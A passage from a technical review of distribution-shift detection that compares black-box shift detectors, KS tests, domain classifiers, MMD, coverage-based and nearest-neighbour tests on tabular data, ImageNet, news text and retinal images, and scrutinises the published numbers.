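| Knock-out | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Only-one | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Small noise | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Medium noise | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial, ZOO | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Adversarial, Boundary | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Joint subsampling | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
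| Subsampling | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Under-sampling | 0.45 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Over-sampling | 0.57 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Average rank | 3.54 | 4.63 | 2.63 | 3.58 | 3.65 | 2.96 |

The standard deviation of the rates across the 21 datasets is often above 0.4, which gives a standard error of about 0.1.

The study also checks the ranks with the Nemenyi test, which sets the minimum significant difference between two average ranks. By the usual formula, that minimum is 1.65 for six detectors and 21 datasets. KS on raw features beats BBSDs by more than this only on under-sampling and over-sampling. On changes in class proportions, BBSDs leads by less than the minimum. It is ahead of the domain classifier by 1.53 ranks on knock-outs and 1.38 on only-one, and ahead of KS on raw features by even less.

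The advantage of BBSDs on changed class proportions holds on average over many tables but not on every table. Dataiku's *Towards Reliable MLOps with Drift Detectors* describes 28 shifts of the electricity data, one of the 21 datasets. On that data, the domain classifier needed fewer rows than BBSDs to detect changed class proportions and resampling, but BBSDs did better on adversarial noise.

### Why the detectors differ

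#### Class proportions

Most knock-outs in this study are small. In the income data, 76% of people belong to the larger class. Removing 40% of that class lowers its share by 10.5 percentage points, and removing 25% lowers it by 5.6. A perfect classifier's predictions would show the full change, so a test with a threshold of 0.066 would usually detect the larger change and often miss the smaller one. In the fraud data, 99.83% of rows belong to one class, and removing 40% of that class changes its share by only 0.1 points. No detector could find that change in 2,000 rows, and the rate of 0.23 for BBSDs partly reflects such cases.

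A change in class share shifts a single feature's distribution less than it shifts the classifier's output. If the two classes' cumulative distributions differ by at most g in some column, a change of δ in the class share produces a gap of at most δ × g. With 100 columns, the KS threshold at n = 1,000 is about 0.09, so a change of 10.5 points is detectable only if g is at least 0.87. Few columns separate the classes that well. The random forest usually separates them better because it combines the columns, and it leaves only two outputs to test.

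The domain classifier has the hardest task. Even given every row's true class, it could distinguish source from target with only 55% accuracy in the larger of the two income examples. It has to learn this small difference from some of the rows and then detect it in the rest.

The best detection rate for only-one is 0.60, although a target made up of a single class should be easy to detect. The rate is probably low because there were too few rows. The rarest class makes up at most 47% of any dataset, so 2,000 target rows cannot supply 1,000 rows of it. In ten of the datasets it makes up less than a tenth of the rows, which leaves fewer than 200, and in the fraud data it leaves three or four. Unless rows were repeated, the actual sample for this shift must have been smaller than the stated n.

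#### Noise and adversarial changes

Noise changes columns directly, so detectors that work on columns find it. Many tabular columns, such as capital gains, hold whole numbers or are mostly zero, so a little noise is easy to detect in them, as it probably was in the black borders of MNIST images. PCA mixes these columns with others that vary more, which would explain why it finds only 24% of small noise shifts.

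BBSDs detects 74% of the small noise shifts, whereas on images it detected the weakest noise no more often than chance. But the noise levels are not comparable, and a random forest is not trained to ignore noise. BBSDh detects 4%, because small noise rarely changes the predicted class.

Both adversarial attacks are designed to change the model's predictions, which should make them easier for BBSDs to detect. But if an attack changes as many predictions from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes", the class proportions stay the same, and the shift can be detected only from the probabilities. The ZOO attack may also have failed on some tables, because it estimates the direction of change from very small steps, and a random forest's output is constant between split points. For KS on raw features, the rate of 0.43 has a standard deviation of 0.51, so on nearly every dataset the test detected either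 all of these shifts or none.

#### Selection bias

BBSDs is weakest here because the selection rules act on the features, and the forest's outputs change only to the extent that it uses those features. A rule that drops low values shifts the affected columns whether or not the forest uses them.

Joint subsampling is the one shift that PCA finds most often, at 0.38. Removing rows far from the mean narrows each column slightly. Columns that rise and fall together narrow together, and their common component probably changes more than any one of them.

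Selection bias also accounts for most of the reversal. Over all ten shifts, the average detection rate at n = 1,000 is 0.67 for KS on raw features and 0.49 for BBSDs. Over the six shifts without selection bias, the rates are 0.63 and 0.56. With 21 datasets, that difference is too small to rank the two methods.

### When the deployed model is poor

A classifier close to random guessing passes on little of a change in class proportions, as Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt proved for some label shifts. They tested whether this also holds in practice by making the random forest worse on purpose, replacing its answers at random with a probability between 0 and 0.5. These are BBSDs' detection rates at n = 1,000, with the model's reported accuracy at the top:

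| Shift | 40% | 44% | 52% | 63% | 75% | 87% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock-out | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Small noise | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Medium noise | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Adversarial, Boundary | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Under-sampling | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Over-sampling | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

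The detection rate falls most steeply at different accuracies for different shifts. A drop in accuracy from 87% to 75% more than halves the rate for under-sampling but barely changes it for noise, which stays detectable until accuracy falls towards 50%. A shift that is only just detectable with a good model is missed as soon as the model's outputs carry slightly less information.

The direction agrees with the theory, but the exact numbers are doubtful. If a model is right 87% of the time and half of its answers are replaced at random, the untouched half alone gives an accuracy of 43.5%, and some random answers will also be right, so the reported 40% is too low. The rates for the intact model also differ from those in the main comparison, where the rate for subsampling is 0.42 instead of 0.10.

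The experiment raises the question of whether the main ranking understates BBSDs. A forest trained on 1,000 rows is a poor substitute for a deployed model when the income data has almost 49,000 rows, and 1,000 rows of the fraud data contain only about two frauds. Training the model on all the available rows might have improved BBSDs, but it would not have helped KS tests on raw features, which don't use the model.

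### Significance levels from unshifted data

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt propose two remedies. One is to replace Bonferroni's cut-off of 0.025 with cut-offs calibrated on unshifted splits, which average 0.089 for BBSDs on binary tasks. Calibration takes 100 test runs per dataset, and the same cut-off can be reused for every later check.

Calibration helps BBSDs and KS on raw features but makes little difference to the domain classifier, which runs a single test and so has no multiple-testing correction to undo. In a joint ranking of the three detectors with and without calibration, the mean rank over the ten shifts improves from 4.40 to 3.41 for BBSDs, from 3.51 to 2.29 for KS on raw features, and from 3.80 to 3.60 for the domain classifier.

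By these ranks, calibration widens the gap between BBSDs and KS on raw features from 0.89 to 1.12, although the study concludes that it brings BBSDs and the feature-based tests closer together. Correlated features make the Bonferroni correction too strict for the feature tests as well. That strictness did not cause the reversal, because after calibration BBSDs still ranks first on the two class-proportion shifts and KS on raw features still ranks first on the other eight.

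A cut-off estimated from 100 runs is also imprecise. Even if the runs were independent, the true false-positive rate at a nominal 5% could easily be between 2% and 9%. On the three most unbalanced datasets, nearly all of BBSDs' p-values are close to 1 when there is no shift, and the study leaves that problem to later research.

### Pairing detectors

The other remedy is to combine a test on the outputs with one on the features, since each finds shifts that the other misses. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of a shift that a test on the outputs alone would miss. A model adds two features, one spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. If the two ranges swap, each feature takes values it never had before, but the distribution of the sums stays the same.

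Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt tried three combinations: BBSDs with KS on raw features, BBSDs with the domain classifier, and a domain classifier that receives the model's predictions as extra columns. The two pairs reject if either member does, at a stricter level to allow for the two chances. The table shows accuracy, the share of correct decisions over the ten shifts and one case without a shift:

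| n | BBSDs | KS, raw features | Domain classifier | BBSDs + KS, calibrated | BBSDs + domain classifier, calibrated | Domain classifier with predictions, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 2,000 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

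BBSDs with KS is the best choice at every sample size. At n = 1,000 it detects 34% of knock-outs, more than either member alone, and still detects all under-sampling and over-sampling. A classifier that gets the predictions as extra columns does less well. It detects 1% of knock-outs and 17% of subsampling shifts, compared with 70% of subsampling shifts without the predictions.

The gain from 0.69 to 0.75 combines the effects of pairing and calibration, because the pair uses calibrated cut-offs and the single detectors do not. A fair comparison would be between the pair and calibrated KS on raw features, but the study does not report that detector's accuracy. Pairing must help detect shifts in class proportions, where BBSDs is stronger, but its share of the overall gain is unknown.

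### Weaknesses in the scoring

The accuracy measure hardly penalises false alarms. Only one of its eleven cases has no shift, so a detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.09 and one that always does scores 0.91, higher than any score in the table. The single detectors scored 0.10 and 0.11 at n = 10, so they found almost no shifts.

False alarms may have lowered the winning pair's published accuracy. Its ten detection rates at n = 1,000 average 0.754. With a false-positive rate of 5%, its accuracy should be about 0.77, but the reported accuracy is 0.75, which would require false alarms in roughly 20% to 38% of the unshifted cases. The same calculation for BBSDs alone gives a false-alarm rate of at most 2%. A misprint or some missing runs could also explain the discrepancy. The study claims that calibration preserves the desired false-positive rate, but it illustrates this on only one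 dataset.

The study's rule for counting detections is also unclear. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt write that they averaged the p-values over the runs and compared the average with the significance level. This would be very strict. Four p-values near zero and one of 0.30 average 0.06, so the shift would count as missed. Without any shift, five independent p-values would average below 0.05 about once in 120,000 attempts.

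Some published rates do not fit that description. Over-sampling has one setting, so under this rule each of the 21 datasets would count as 0 or 1, and the lowest possible rate above zero would be 0.048. BBSDh's rate there is 0.02, which would fit a count of single runs if two datasets each had one rejection in five runs. But counting single runs does not explain the domain classifier's rate of 0.00 on knock-outs, because a test at the 5% level should reject about ten times by chance in 210 runs.

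Finally, the study leaves out MMD and all other multivariate tests, because Rabanser and colleagues had found them comparable to univariate tests on images. None of those image shifts targeted correlations, so the finding may not carry over to tables. Mougan and colleagues raised the correlation between two normally distributed features from 0 to 0.2 and drew 50,000 rows from each version. KS tests on the two columns gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. The same tests on Shapley values, which divide each prediction into contributions from each feature, gave two p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The model predicted the product of the two features, so it had learned the relationship that changed.

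### Comparisons from 2026

Two newer studies bear on the ranking, and both favour tests that do not rely on the outputs. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, studied tabular foundation models, which a developer trains once on millions of artificial datasets and which then classify new rows after reading a labelled table, without further training. The seven ordinary tables in their benchmark contain no artificial noise. They mostly involve different groups or conditions, such as women in the income data. These are the detection rates with batches of 128 rows, at cut-offs meant to give every detector a false-positive rate of 5%:

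| Dataset | Fall in accuracy (points) | BBSDs | Same idea on the model's embedding | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | −9.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Diabetes readmission | −2.3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Credit default | 2.8 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Folktables income | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Bank marketing | 4.4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Heart disease | 15.6 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Forest cover type | 83.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

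MMD found every shift, and BBSDs found 70% of them on average. This supports the 2021 result under better conditions, because the deployed models are much stronger than a forest trained on 1,000 rows and the false-positive rates are matched. It also suggests that leaving out MMD was a loss. None of the seven shifts changes only the class proportions, which is the best case for BBSDs.

Nguyen and colleagues read the table differently. They want an alarm only when accuracy falls by more than 4.8 points, so MMD's perfect record on the first five datasets counts against it. By the same standard, BBSDs is correct when it raises no alarm in 76% of batches on credit default and 71% on Folktables. On the income data, every detector in the table raises an alarm even though accuracy rises.

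*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) used the income data with 14 features and shifted only age, by up to 20 years over ten days. With 200 rows a day and the largest shift, KS on each feature separately raised an alarm on 90% of the days, a domain classifier on 46% and MMD on none. KS on raw features also ranked first in Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt's comparison, but there the domain classifier came close behind. Their domain classifier was a random forest with a significance test, while Singh used logistic regression, a simpler linear model, with a fixed threshold on how well it separated the two samples.

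MMD's complete failure is probably due to its settings, because another kernel statistic, the least-squares density difference, reached 74%. The income data includes a census weight whose values reach the hundreds of thousands. Without rescaling, this column dominates the distances in the kernel, and a 20-year difference in age has no visible effect.

The false alarms in Singh's study are also hard to interpret. The results with and without a Bonferroni correction are identical in every cell. Fourteen independent uncorrected tests at α = 0.05 would raise a false alarm on about half of all days, but KS raised one on fewer than 1% of days. The software probably applied the stricter Bonferroni level in both versions. If it also did this for MMD, which runs only one test and needs no correction, the stricter level would have further lowered MMD's detection rate.

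## Neural-network embeddings on ImageNet and on text

A deep classifier computes its softmax probabilities from an embedding, the list of numbers in the layer just before the output. On small images, Arnal and colleagues detected more shifts using hidden layers than using softmax outputs. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the better choice depends on the network, the test and the sample size. Text has no pixels or columns to compare, so a test on text needs some kind of embedding.

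### Softmax outputs and embeddings on ImageNet

In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) ran KS tests and MMD on both representations. The pretrained networks were ResNet50 (a 50-layer convolutional network), MobileNetV3-S (a small network designed for phones) and ViT-T (a small vision transformer). They randomly split ImageNet's 50,000 validation images 15 times, each time using 49,000 as the source sample and drawing target samples ("windows") of 10 to 1,000 images from the other 1,000. The KS tests used all 49,000 source images, but MMD used only 1,000 because of the computation it requires.

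There are 18 injected shifts. The last three columns give the fall in accuracy in percentage points, from the mildest setting to the most harmful:

| Shift | Settings | ResNet50 | MobileNetV3-S | ViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, fast gradient sign | four strengths | 3.7–21.2 | 3.2–20.8 | 3.0–16.6 |
| Adversarial, projected gradient descent (ten small steps) | one strength | 5.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
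| Gaussian noise | standard deviation 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1 | 1.4–34.3 | 2.4–51.4 | 3.7–74.9 |
| Rotation | 5, 10, 20, 25 degrees | 3.7–12.1 | 2.8–15.3 | 4.2–14.5 |
| Zooming out | to 90%, 70%, 50% | 1.8–14.8 | 4.0–28.3 | 3.4–29.4 |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside the 1,000 classes) | – | – | – | – |
| ImageNet-A (natural photographs that mislead classifiers) | – | – | – | – |

Every shift alters or replaces all the images in the window. The comparison therefore leaves out shifts that affect only a small fraction of the images, which were hard to detect in the 2019 study, and knock-outs, which softmax outputs are well suited to detect. The same shift setting can also affect one network much more than another. The strongest noise leaves ResNet50 with 46% accuracy and ViT-T with less than 1%, so a higher score on ViT-T does not mean that its representation is better.

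#### AUROC

Bar-Shalom and colleagues use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) as their main measure and do not fix a significance level. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate across all alarm thresholds. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen shifted window gets a higher shift score than a randomly chosen unshifted one. Random guessing scores 50%, and perfect detection scores 100%.

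AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't penalize a test for rejecting too rarely at its nominal level. This removes the handicap that the Bonferroni correction gave BBSDs on tabular data. But AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, including ones that no user would accept, and it doesn't show whether α = 0.05 produces 5% false alarms.

#### How the better representation changes

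These are the AUROC values in per cent over all shifts:

| Network | Representation | Test | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 200 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Softmax | KS | 61 | 87 | 94 | 100 |
| ResNet50 | Embedding | KS | 72 | 81 | 76 | 86 |
| ResNet50 | Softmax | MMD | 54 | 73 | 79 | 85 |
| ResNet50 | Embedding | MMD | 75 | 87 | 83 | 83 |
| MobileNetV3-S | Softmax | KS | 71 | 89 | 95 | 100 |
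| MobileNetV3-S | Embedding | KS | 63 | 77 | 84 | 79 |
| MobileNetV3-S | Softmax | MMD | 75 | 86 | 87 | 90 |
| MobileNetV3-S | Embedding | MMD | 67 | 72 | 89 | 82 |
| ViT-T | Softmax | KS | 62 | 82 | 88 | 98 |
| ViT-T | Embedding | KS | 68 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
| ViT-T | Softmax | MMD | 58 | 77 | 80 | 93 |
| ViT-T | Embedding | MMD | 61 | 82 | 82 | 77 |

With MMD on ResNet50, embeddings score 75 and softmax outputs 54 at n = 10, but the two are about level at n = 1,000. On ViT-T, embeddings score slightly higher up to n = 200, but at n = 1,000 softmax outputs score 93 and embeddings 77. On MobileNetV3-S, softmax outputs already score higher at n = 10. With KS tests, softmax outputs end up 14 to 21 points higher on all three networks.

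Small differences in this table mean little, because each value seems to compare the shifted windows with only 15 unshifted ones, one per split. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 4 points for an AUROC of 83 and about 7 for one of 54. The gap between 75 and 54 is a little over two standard errors, and the gap between 93 and 77 is about three.

Embeddings do well in small windows because they detect some shifts at once, and they improve little afterwards because they hardly detect others at all. On ResNet50, the AUROC for three separate shifts was:

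| Shift | Combination | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 200 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | Softmax + KS | 62 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet-O | Embedding + MMD | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weak adversarial change | Softmax + KS | 32 | 64 | 80 | 100 |
| Weak adversarial change | Embedding + MMD | 61 | 72 | 63 | 70 |
| Zooming out to 90% | Softmax + KS | 42 | 61 | 91 | 100 |
| Zooming out to 90% | Embedding + MMD | 57 | 68 | 28 | 18 |

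An unfamiliar object probably produces an unusual pattern across the whole embedding, and ten such photographs are enough for MMD to detect the shift. A slight zoom changes each number in the embedding by much less than the ordinary difference between photographs of a dog and a bridge. The softmax outputs respond to the zoom more uniformly. If the network becomes a little less confident, many of the 999 small probabilities rise together, and a KS test can detect this. With 1,000 images, KS tests on the softmax outputs separated every zoomed window from every unshifted one, although the zoom lowers ResNet50's accuracy by only 1.8 points.

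The AUROC of 18 for embeddings is odd because it means the unshifted windows usually had higher shift scores than the shifted ones. With 15 windows of each kind, the standard error at chance level is about 11 points, so 18 is about three standard errors below the chance level of 50. Random variation is therefore a poor explanation, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues don't offer another one.

On softmax outputs, KS beats MMD at n = 1,000 on all three networks, as it did on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Part of KS's lead may come from its larger source sample. With 1,000 target images, comparing against 1,000 source images gives about 40% more sampling noise than comparing against 49,000. With ten target images, the size of the source sample makes almost no difference.

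### The coverage-based detector

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also built a detector that reduces each image to one number, the network's confidence. They define confidence as one minus the entropy of the softmax outputs, and entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability. The share of images with confidence at or above a threshold θ is the coverage at θ. The detector works as follows:

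1. Choose ten target coverages spread evenly between 0.1 and 1, leaving out 1 itself.
2. For each target, sort the source images by confidence and find, by binary search, a threshold θ and a lower bound b on the coverage. The bound comes from the binomial distribution. With 99% probability, the true coverage for source-like images is at least b.
3. In each new window, measure the actual coverage ĉ at each of the ten thresholds.
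4. Average the shortfalls, counting a coverage above its bound as zero:

V = (1/10) × sum over the ten thresholds of max(0, b − ĉ)

5. Use a one-sided t-test to check whether V is greater than zero.

The p-value in step 5 is unreliable because Bar-Shalom and colleagues expect the coverage of a single unshifted window to stay above b, which is a lower bound only on long-run coverage. With 49,000 source images and a target coverage of 0.5, the bound is only about 0.007 below the true coverage, while the coverage of a 1,000-image window varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.016. About a third of unshifted 1,000-image windows would therefore fall below the bound, as would about half of unshifted ten-image windows. AUROC is unaffected because it depends only on the order of the scores, but a user would have to set the alarm threshold from unshifted windows.

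At n = 10, the coverage detector has an AUROC of 78 on ResNet50, 80 on MobileNetV3-S and 89 on ViT-T, higher than any two-sample test. At n = 50, its AUROC is 94 or 95 on all three. By n = 1,000, KS on softmax outputs performs about as well.

The lead at n = 10 depends on the measure. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also report the share of shifted windows that a detector misses when its threshold lets 95% of unshifted windows pass. (They label it a false-positive rate because they treat unshifted windows as the positive class.) Subtracting it from 100% gives a detection rate at a false-positive rate of at most 5%, here for ResNet50:

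| Detector | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax + KS | 33% | 73% | 99% |
| Embedding + KS | 44% | 63% | 74% |
| Softmax + MMD | 28% | 44% | 63% |
| Embedding + MMD | 30% | 63% | 74% |
| Coverage | 16% | 83% | 99% |

At n = 10, the detector with the highest AUROC has the lowest detection rate. These rates are rough, because with 15 unshifted windows the threshold depends on the single most extreme one. But they show that a detector can have the highest AUROC and still be useless in practice at that sample size.

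Using ten thresholds matters more than the bounds. ImageNet-O lowered the coverage most at a target of about 0.4 and not at all at 0.9, so the network gave fewer very confident answers but no more very unconfident ones. At n = 1,000, a t-test on the average top probability had an AUROC of only 42 on this shift, while the coverage detector reached 100. Using only one target coverage also gave poor results. The detector in effect compares the cumulative distributions of a single number at ten points, which resembles a KS test on the entropy. Such a test would need no Bonferroni correction and might do about as well, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues did not include it.

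Because V counts only shortfalls, the detector can't detect a shift that makes the network more confident. It would also miss many knock-outs, since removing a class of average difficulty leaves the distribution of confidence almost unchanged.

The detector is fast because it stores only the ten thresholds and bounds. With a simulated source sample of one million images and a window of ten, it took 0.0005 seconds, while KS on softmax outputs took 95 seconds. Much of the KS time probably goes into sorting the source values, which a user could do once in advance.

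### Sports articles in a news collection

Text embeddings turn each document into a list of numbers, and what those numbers represent depends on how the embedding was built. According to Seldon's *Text drift detection on IMDB movie reviews*, part of the documentation for a drift-detection library, the choice of embedding has a large effect on the kind of drift a test detects.

Sodar and Sekseria (2023), in *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction*, compared three embeddings on AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. They drew 15,000 training articles from the world, business and science categories. They then varied the share of sports articles in the target samples from 0% to 100%, drawing five samples of 5,000 articles each at every level.

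One embedding is TF-IDF, which gives each word a weight that rises with its frequency in the article and falls with its frequency in the collection. They compressed it with latent semantic analysis (LSA), which finds groups of words that occur together. Another is doc2vec, a small network that learns a vector for each document by predicting its words. The third is BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. The table shows the mean p-values, which for KS already include the Bonferroni correction:

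| Embedding | KS, no sports | MMD, no sports | KS, 10% sports | MMD, 10% sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with LSA | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| doc2vec | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| doc2vec with PCA | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BERT with PCA | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With 25% sports or more, every mean p-value is 0.00. Sodar and Sekseria conclude that BERT is the best embedding and that KS is more reliable than MMD, because MMD on TF-IDF rejects even when nothing has changed.

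The false alarms probably come from the embeddings, not from MMD. When there is no shift, the p-values of a valid permutation test average about 0.5, and MMD on BERT averages 0.43. On doc2vec the average is 0.07, and five independent p-values would average that low about once in 20,000 attempts. Sodar and Sekseria seem to have fitted TF-IDF and doc2vec to the same 15,000 articles they then used as the source sample, whereas BERT was trained on other text. Reusing the articles this way can make the test reject when there is no shift. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their training and source images separate.

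The shift is also too easy to detect for the results to rank the tests. If BERT's embedding has the usual 768 dimensions and the source sample is all 15,000 articles, the KS threshold at n = 5,000 is about 0.037. With 10% sports articles, KS detects the change if the cumulative distributions of sports and other articles differ by 0.37 at some point in any single dimension. With 500 articles, the threshold would be 0.103, and a 10% shifted fraction can produce a gap of at most 0.10. A comparison at that size might have separated KS from MMD.

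### Univariate and multivariate tests on text

Other studies of text contradict Sodar and Sekseria's findings on the KS test. *Drift Detection in Text Data with Document Embeddings* (Feldhans and colleagues, 2021) compared detectors on Amazon movie reviews and tweets about the 2020 US election, with varying amounts of drift. MMD and the least-squares density difference outperformed KS tests run on each embedding dimension separately. All the detectors tended to do better on embeddings with fewer dimensions.

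This is the opposite of the 2019 result for softmax outputs. A likely reason is that a new topic slightly changes hundreds of dimensions of a text embedding, as image shifts may have done to the autoencoder codes. If a shift moves each of 768 independent dimensions by a tenth of a standard deviation, the KS statistic in each dimension is only 0.04, far below the threshold of about 0.10 for 1,000 documents on each side. But the samples' centres are 2.8 standard deviations apart in the full space, which a multivariate test can detect easily.

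KS can still detect a change that is large enough. Abdelwahab and Martens (*Investigation of Drift Detection for Clinical Text Classification*, 2023) found that both KS and MMD detected changes in drug reviews from a limited number of source and target reviews. They also proposed repeated sub-sampling to make the results more stable.

The choice of embedding may matter as much as the choice of test. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) changed the mix of texts in collections of newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews, and measured the drift with a clustering algorithm instead of a two-sample test. Embeddings from large language models were generally the most sensitive to drift, according to *The Advantage of Language Model-Based Embeddings*, a summary by Fiddler AI, the monitoring company where most of the team worked. Word2Vec, an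 older method that learns one vector per word, was generally poor, while TF-IDF and BERT did well in some cases and badly in others. Sensitivity is weaker evidence than a detection rate, because a measure that rises quickly with drift may also vary a lot without it.

Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*, used the deployed classifier's own embeddings for text, images and audio. Their detector, DriftLens, treats the embeddings of the source data and of each new window as normally distributed, and summarises each set by its means and covariances. It raises an alarm when the distance between the two distributions exceeds a threshold estimated from historical data. It also repeats the comparison for each predicted label to show which classes have changed.

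Comparing covariances can detect changes in correlation between dimensions, which KS tests on separate dimensions miss. But a full covariance matrix for d dimensions needs at least d independent embeddings, so a window of 500 texts is too small for 768 dimensions, and each label has even fewer texts. DriftLens therefore reduces the number of dimensions first. Greco and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier detectors in 15 of 17 use cases, ran at least five times faster, and produced distances that correlated at 0.85 or higher with the actual amount of drift. DriftLens would miss a shift that leaves the means and covariances unchanged, however large the window.

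### A nearest-neighbour test

Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, replaced kernels with nearest neighbours. Their test pools the two samples, finds the k nearest neighbours of each source example and counts how many of them are also source examples. If the distributions are the same, the expected count is

k × n₁(n₁ − 1)/(n − 1)

where n₁ is the number of source examples and n is the size of the pooled sample. With k = 1 and 250 examples on each side, this is about 125. A much higher count means that source examples cluster together, and the test rejects. Zakharov and colleagues also derive the exact variance of the count under random relabelling of the pooled examples, so they can compute a p-value from a normal approximation without shuffling. The older symmetric version, which Norbert Henze published in 1988, also counts target examples whose neighbours are target examples.

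#### Normal distributions with 250 examples a side

Zakharov and colleagues first tested shifts between normal distributions in 2 to 2,500 dimensions. When only the mean changed, MMD and Hotelling's test, a classical multivariate test for a difference in means, detected the shift most often. ASK-NN was best when only the variance grew, and MMD came close, but the symmetric test lost almost all its power.

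Distances in high dimensions explain both results. With 2,500 dimensions and means five standard deviations apart, the mean shift adds 25 to squared distances of about 5,000, which vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 141. Which point is the nearest neighbour is therefore almost random. MMD averages over all 62,500 source-target pairs, so much of the chance variation cancels.

For the variance shift, suppose the source's standard deviation is 1 and the target's is 2. The average squared distance per dimension is 2 between two source examples, 5 between a source and a target example, and 8 between two target examples. With many dimensions, the nearest neighbour of every example is therefore a source example. ASK-NN counts 250 instead of the expected 125 and rejects. The symmetric test counts 250 from the source examples and none from the target examples, almost exactly the 249.5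 expected without a shift.

ASK-NN would miss a shift in which the target varies less than the source. Nearly every source example then has a target example as its nearest neighbour, so the count of source examples with source neighbours drops towards zero, and the test rejects only when that count is high. Zakharov and colleagues prove that the test detects any fixed difference once the samples are large enough, but 250 examples in 2,500 dimensions are far too few for that result to apply. Their experiments included only targets with larger variance than the source. In deployment, the target's variance can also be smaller, for example if automated accounts begin to send a chatbot thousands of nearly identical messages.

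#### Human and GPT-4 abstracts

Zakharov and colleagues compared human-written abstracts with abstracts generated by GPT-4, using multilingual-e5-large embeddings. Most of the tests, including ASK-NN, rarely missed the difference at moderate sample sizes. Every abstract in the target sample came from GPT-4, so the result doesn't show how well the tests would detect a small share of generated text.

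The false-positive rate of ASK-NN could depart from 5% on these embeddings. The formulas for the mean and variance are exact for any fixed set of points, so the normal approximation is probably at fault. One possible cause is that a few texts are the nearest neighbours of many others, which would make the count's distribution far from normal. Zakharov and colleagues replaced the formula with p-values from shuffled labels. This brought the false-positive rate close to 5% and kept the detection rate high, but it takes more computation than the formula.

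They also used the test to look for hallucinations, answers that the supplied context does not support. The two samples are a language model's internal representations of the words in the prompt and of the words in its response. Over three datasets and two models, ASK-NN had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.78, and MMD between 0.53 and 0.73. Most of the differences between them are no larger than the reported uncertainties. Because the words of a response depend on one another, a p-value that assumes independent examples would be invalid, so the count serves only as a score.

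## Simulated shifts in medical images

Medical studies usually simulate a shift by changing which patients enter the target sample, rather than by altering the images with noise or rotation. In a subgroup shift, a subgroup already present in the source data becomes more or less common. For example, a screening programme might begin to screen mostly women, or mostly patients from a clinic with an older camera. No single image would look unusual, so an outlier detector would miss the shift, but a two-sample test can detect the change in subgroup proportions.

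### Subgroups of retinal photographs

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, looked for a test that a manufacturer could run on a diagnostic system already in use. They had 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients in California. The monitored model is a ResNet-50 that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, on a scale from 0 to 4. It detected between 50% and 79% of the patients who needed a referral (grade 2 or higher), depending on their ethnicity, so a change in the mix of patients could change how many cases it misses.

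In most of the simulated shifts, the target sample contains a single subgroup:

| Target contains only | Share of the source | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Images of merely adequate quality | 40% | 0.60 |
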